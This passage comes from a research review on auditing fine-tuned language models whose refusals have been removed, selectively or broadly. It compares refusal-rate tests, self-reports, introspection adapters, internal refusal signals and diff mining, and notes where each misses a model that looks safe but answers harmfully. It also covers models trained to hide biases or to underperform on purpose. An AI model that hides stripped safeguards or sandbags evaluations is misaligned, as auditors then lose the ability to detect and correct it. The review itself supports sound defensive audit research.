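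None of the eight attacks unlocked only one hazard category. Such an attack could be easier to detect if the training examples make the target obvious, because the agent could then ask the model dozens of questions about that subject. Egler and colleagues even told the agent to consider whether any misalignment is confined to one domain. However, the HEx-PHI benchmark has no category for chemical or biological weapons.

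Reinforcement fine-tuning would be harder to audit from the data alone, because a developer could use the same harmful requests to strengthen refusals or to remove them, depending on which answers the scoring procedure rewards. The agent would also need to inspect the scoring procedure.

### Asking the model to judge requests

It takes less work to ask the fine-tuned model whether it should refuse a request. Kabir and Tiganj asked their altered models three questions about each harmful request: whether it broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance.

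Models altered by reinforcement fine-tuning judged the requests about as well as the originals. Supervised fine-tuning largely destroyed this ability. Abliteration weakened it in Qwen but left it almost intact in Llama.

A model can show good judgement and still be unsafe. An audit that tested only judgement would have passed the reinforcement-trained models, even though their answers to direct requests received the maximum harmfulness score.

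Kabir and Tiganj also told the models to consider, before answering, whether a request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The table shows average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Direct request | With safety reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 4.8 | 4.1 |
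| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The paper describes the effect on the supervised models as negligible. That is fair for Qwen but not for Llama, whose score fell by 2.4 points after supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 after reinforcement fine-tuning. Some of the supervised Llama's drop may come from confused answers rather than refusals.

A model like the reinforcement-trained Qwen could look safe if the test instructions include a reminder about safety. Auditors should therefore phrase requests as an ordinary user would.

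General questions about a model's own safety are even less useful. In the examples that Kabir and Tiganj published, the altered Qwen models mostly answered that they were very likely to refuse harmful requests. Several altered Llama models answered that they were more likely to comply than a typical assistant, but so did the original Llama model.

### Training a model to report what changed

To try to make self-reports more reliable, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of copies of one model known behaviours. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviour, and attached it to models with behaviours not included in the adapter's training.

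Nine of these models complied with harmful requests in code but behaved normally otherwise. A program questioned each model and then made five guesses about what it had learned. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run. The reports mentioned the loss of refusals but not the code, and the adapter had never been trained on a model with its refusals removed.

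The adapter also produces false reports. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models trained to underperform deliberately, and 33.0% of its answers described this behaviour. On similar models without the behaviour, 15.8% of its answers still described it.

Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given hazard category. This is closer to what an auditor of selective unlocking needs. The table compares their new adapter's accuracy on fine-tuned models it was not trained on with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer from the training data.

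| Model | Categories | Adapter | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Seen in training | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Seen in training | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | New | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | New | 51.9% | 51.0% |

The adapter was at best about eight points more accurate than the fixed answer, so it is a weak test on its own. Without an adapter, the fine-tuned models did worse than random guessing. The method also requires the model's weights and many other fine-tuned copies of the same original model, so it would suit a company that hosts many of them better than an outsider with one downloaded model.

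### Comparing the models internally

An auditor with both sets of weights can check whether the fine-tuned model still produces the original's internal signal for refusal. Kabir and Tiganj found that abliteration almost eliminated this signal, as it is designed to do. Reinforcement fine-tuning preserved much more of it than supervised fine-tuning did, and it changed the models' activations least.

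Reinforcement fine-tuning made the models as harmful as the other methods did, but an auditor who looked for a weakened refusal signal or large internal changes could miss it. To detect selective unlocking, the auditor would have to measure the signal separately for each hazard category. A weaker signal in only one category would be suspicious, but an unchanged signal would not prove that the model still refused.

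Other methods look for any trace of what a model learned. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token as they process ordinary web text. It subtracts the original's score from the fine-tuned model's and lists the tokens whose scores most often rise. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in an unrelated text.

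The team tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then to conceal them. The listed tokens pointed to at least a third of the biases. The result depended on the text, since Spanish or multilingual text revealed a bias that concerned answers in Spanish.

A model trained to answer malware requests might similarly favour security terms, but so might one trained on a harmless security manual. An auditor could therefore use the list to choose which subject to test, but not to tell whether the model had lost refusals. Abliteration might leave little trace of this kind, because it doesn't train the model on any text.

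Open-ended comparisons can also find the wrong difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a 2026 comparison of two such methods, reports that both detected harmful advice from a fine-tuned Qwen model but missed that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. For the Gemma model, they instead reported real but unintended side effects of the training.

### What a fair trial would need

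Researchers have tested only one of these approaches on a selectively unlocked model, and the people who ran that test already knew the target.

| Approach | What the auditor needs | Published test on a selectively unlocked model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates by category, before and after | Both models | Yes, on Kimi K2, by the team that altered it |
| Paired test on individual answers | Both models | None found |
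| Expert tests of severe hazards | The altered model, secret questions and specialists | None found |
| Auditing agent | Both models and preferably the training data | None found |
| Self-judgement or trained self-reports | The altered model, plus an adapter for trained reports | None found |
| Internal comparison | Both models' weights or output scores | None found |

A fair trial would not tell the auditors which category had been unlocked. Blind trials of other hidden behaviours suggest that this makes the task much harder. In one trial described by Kocher and colleagues, auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tests, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

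Organisers could mix selectively unlocked models with broadly unlocked and harmless ones, then count detections and false alarms. They could start with the Gemma model from the same study, which is smaller than Kimi K2. Some of the harmless models should be trained on legitimate security material. Otherwise, an auditor could score well by flagging every model trained on security material, whether or not the training had removed any refusals.
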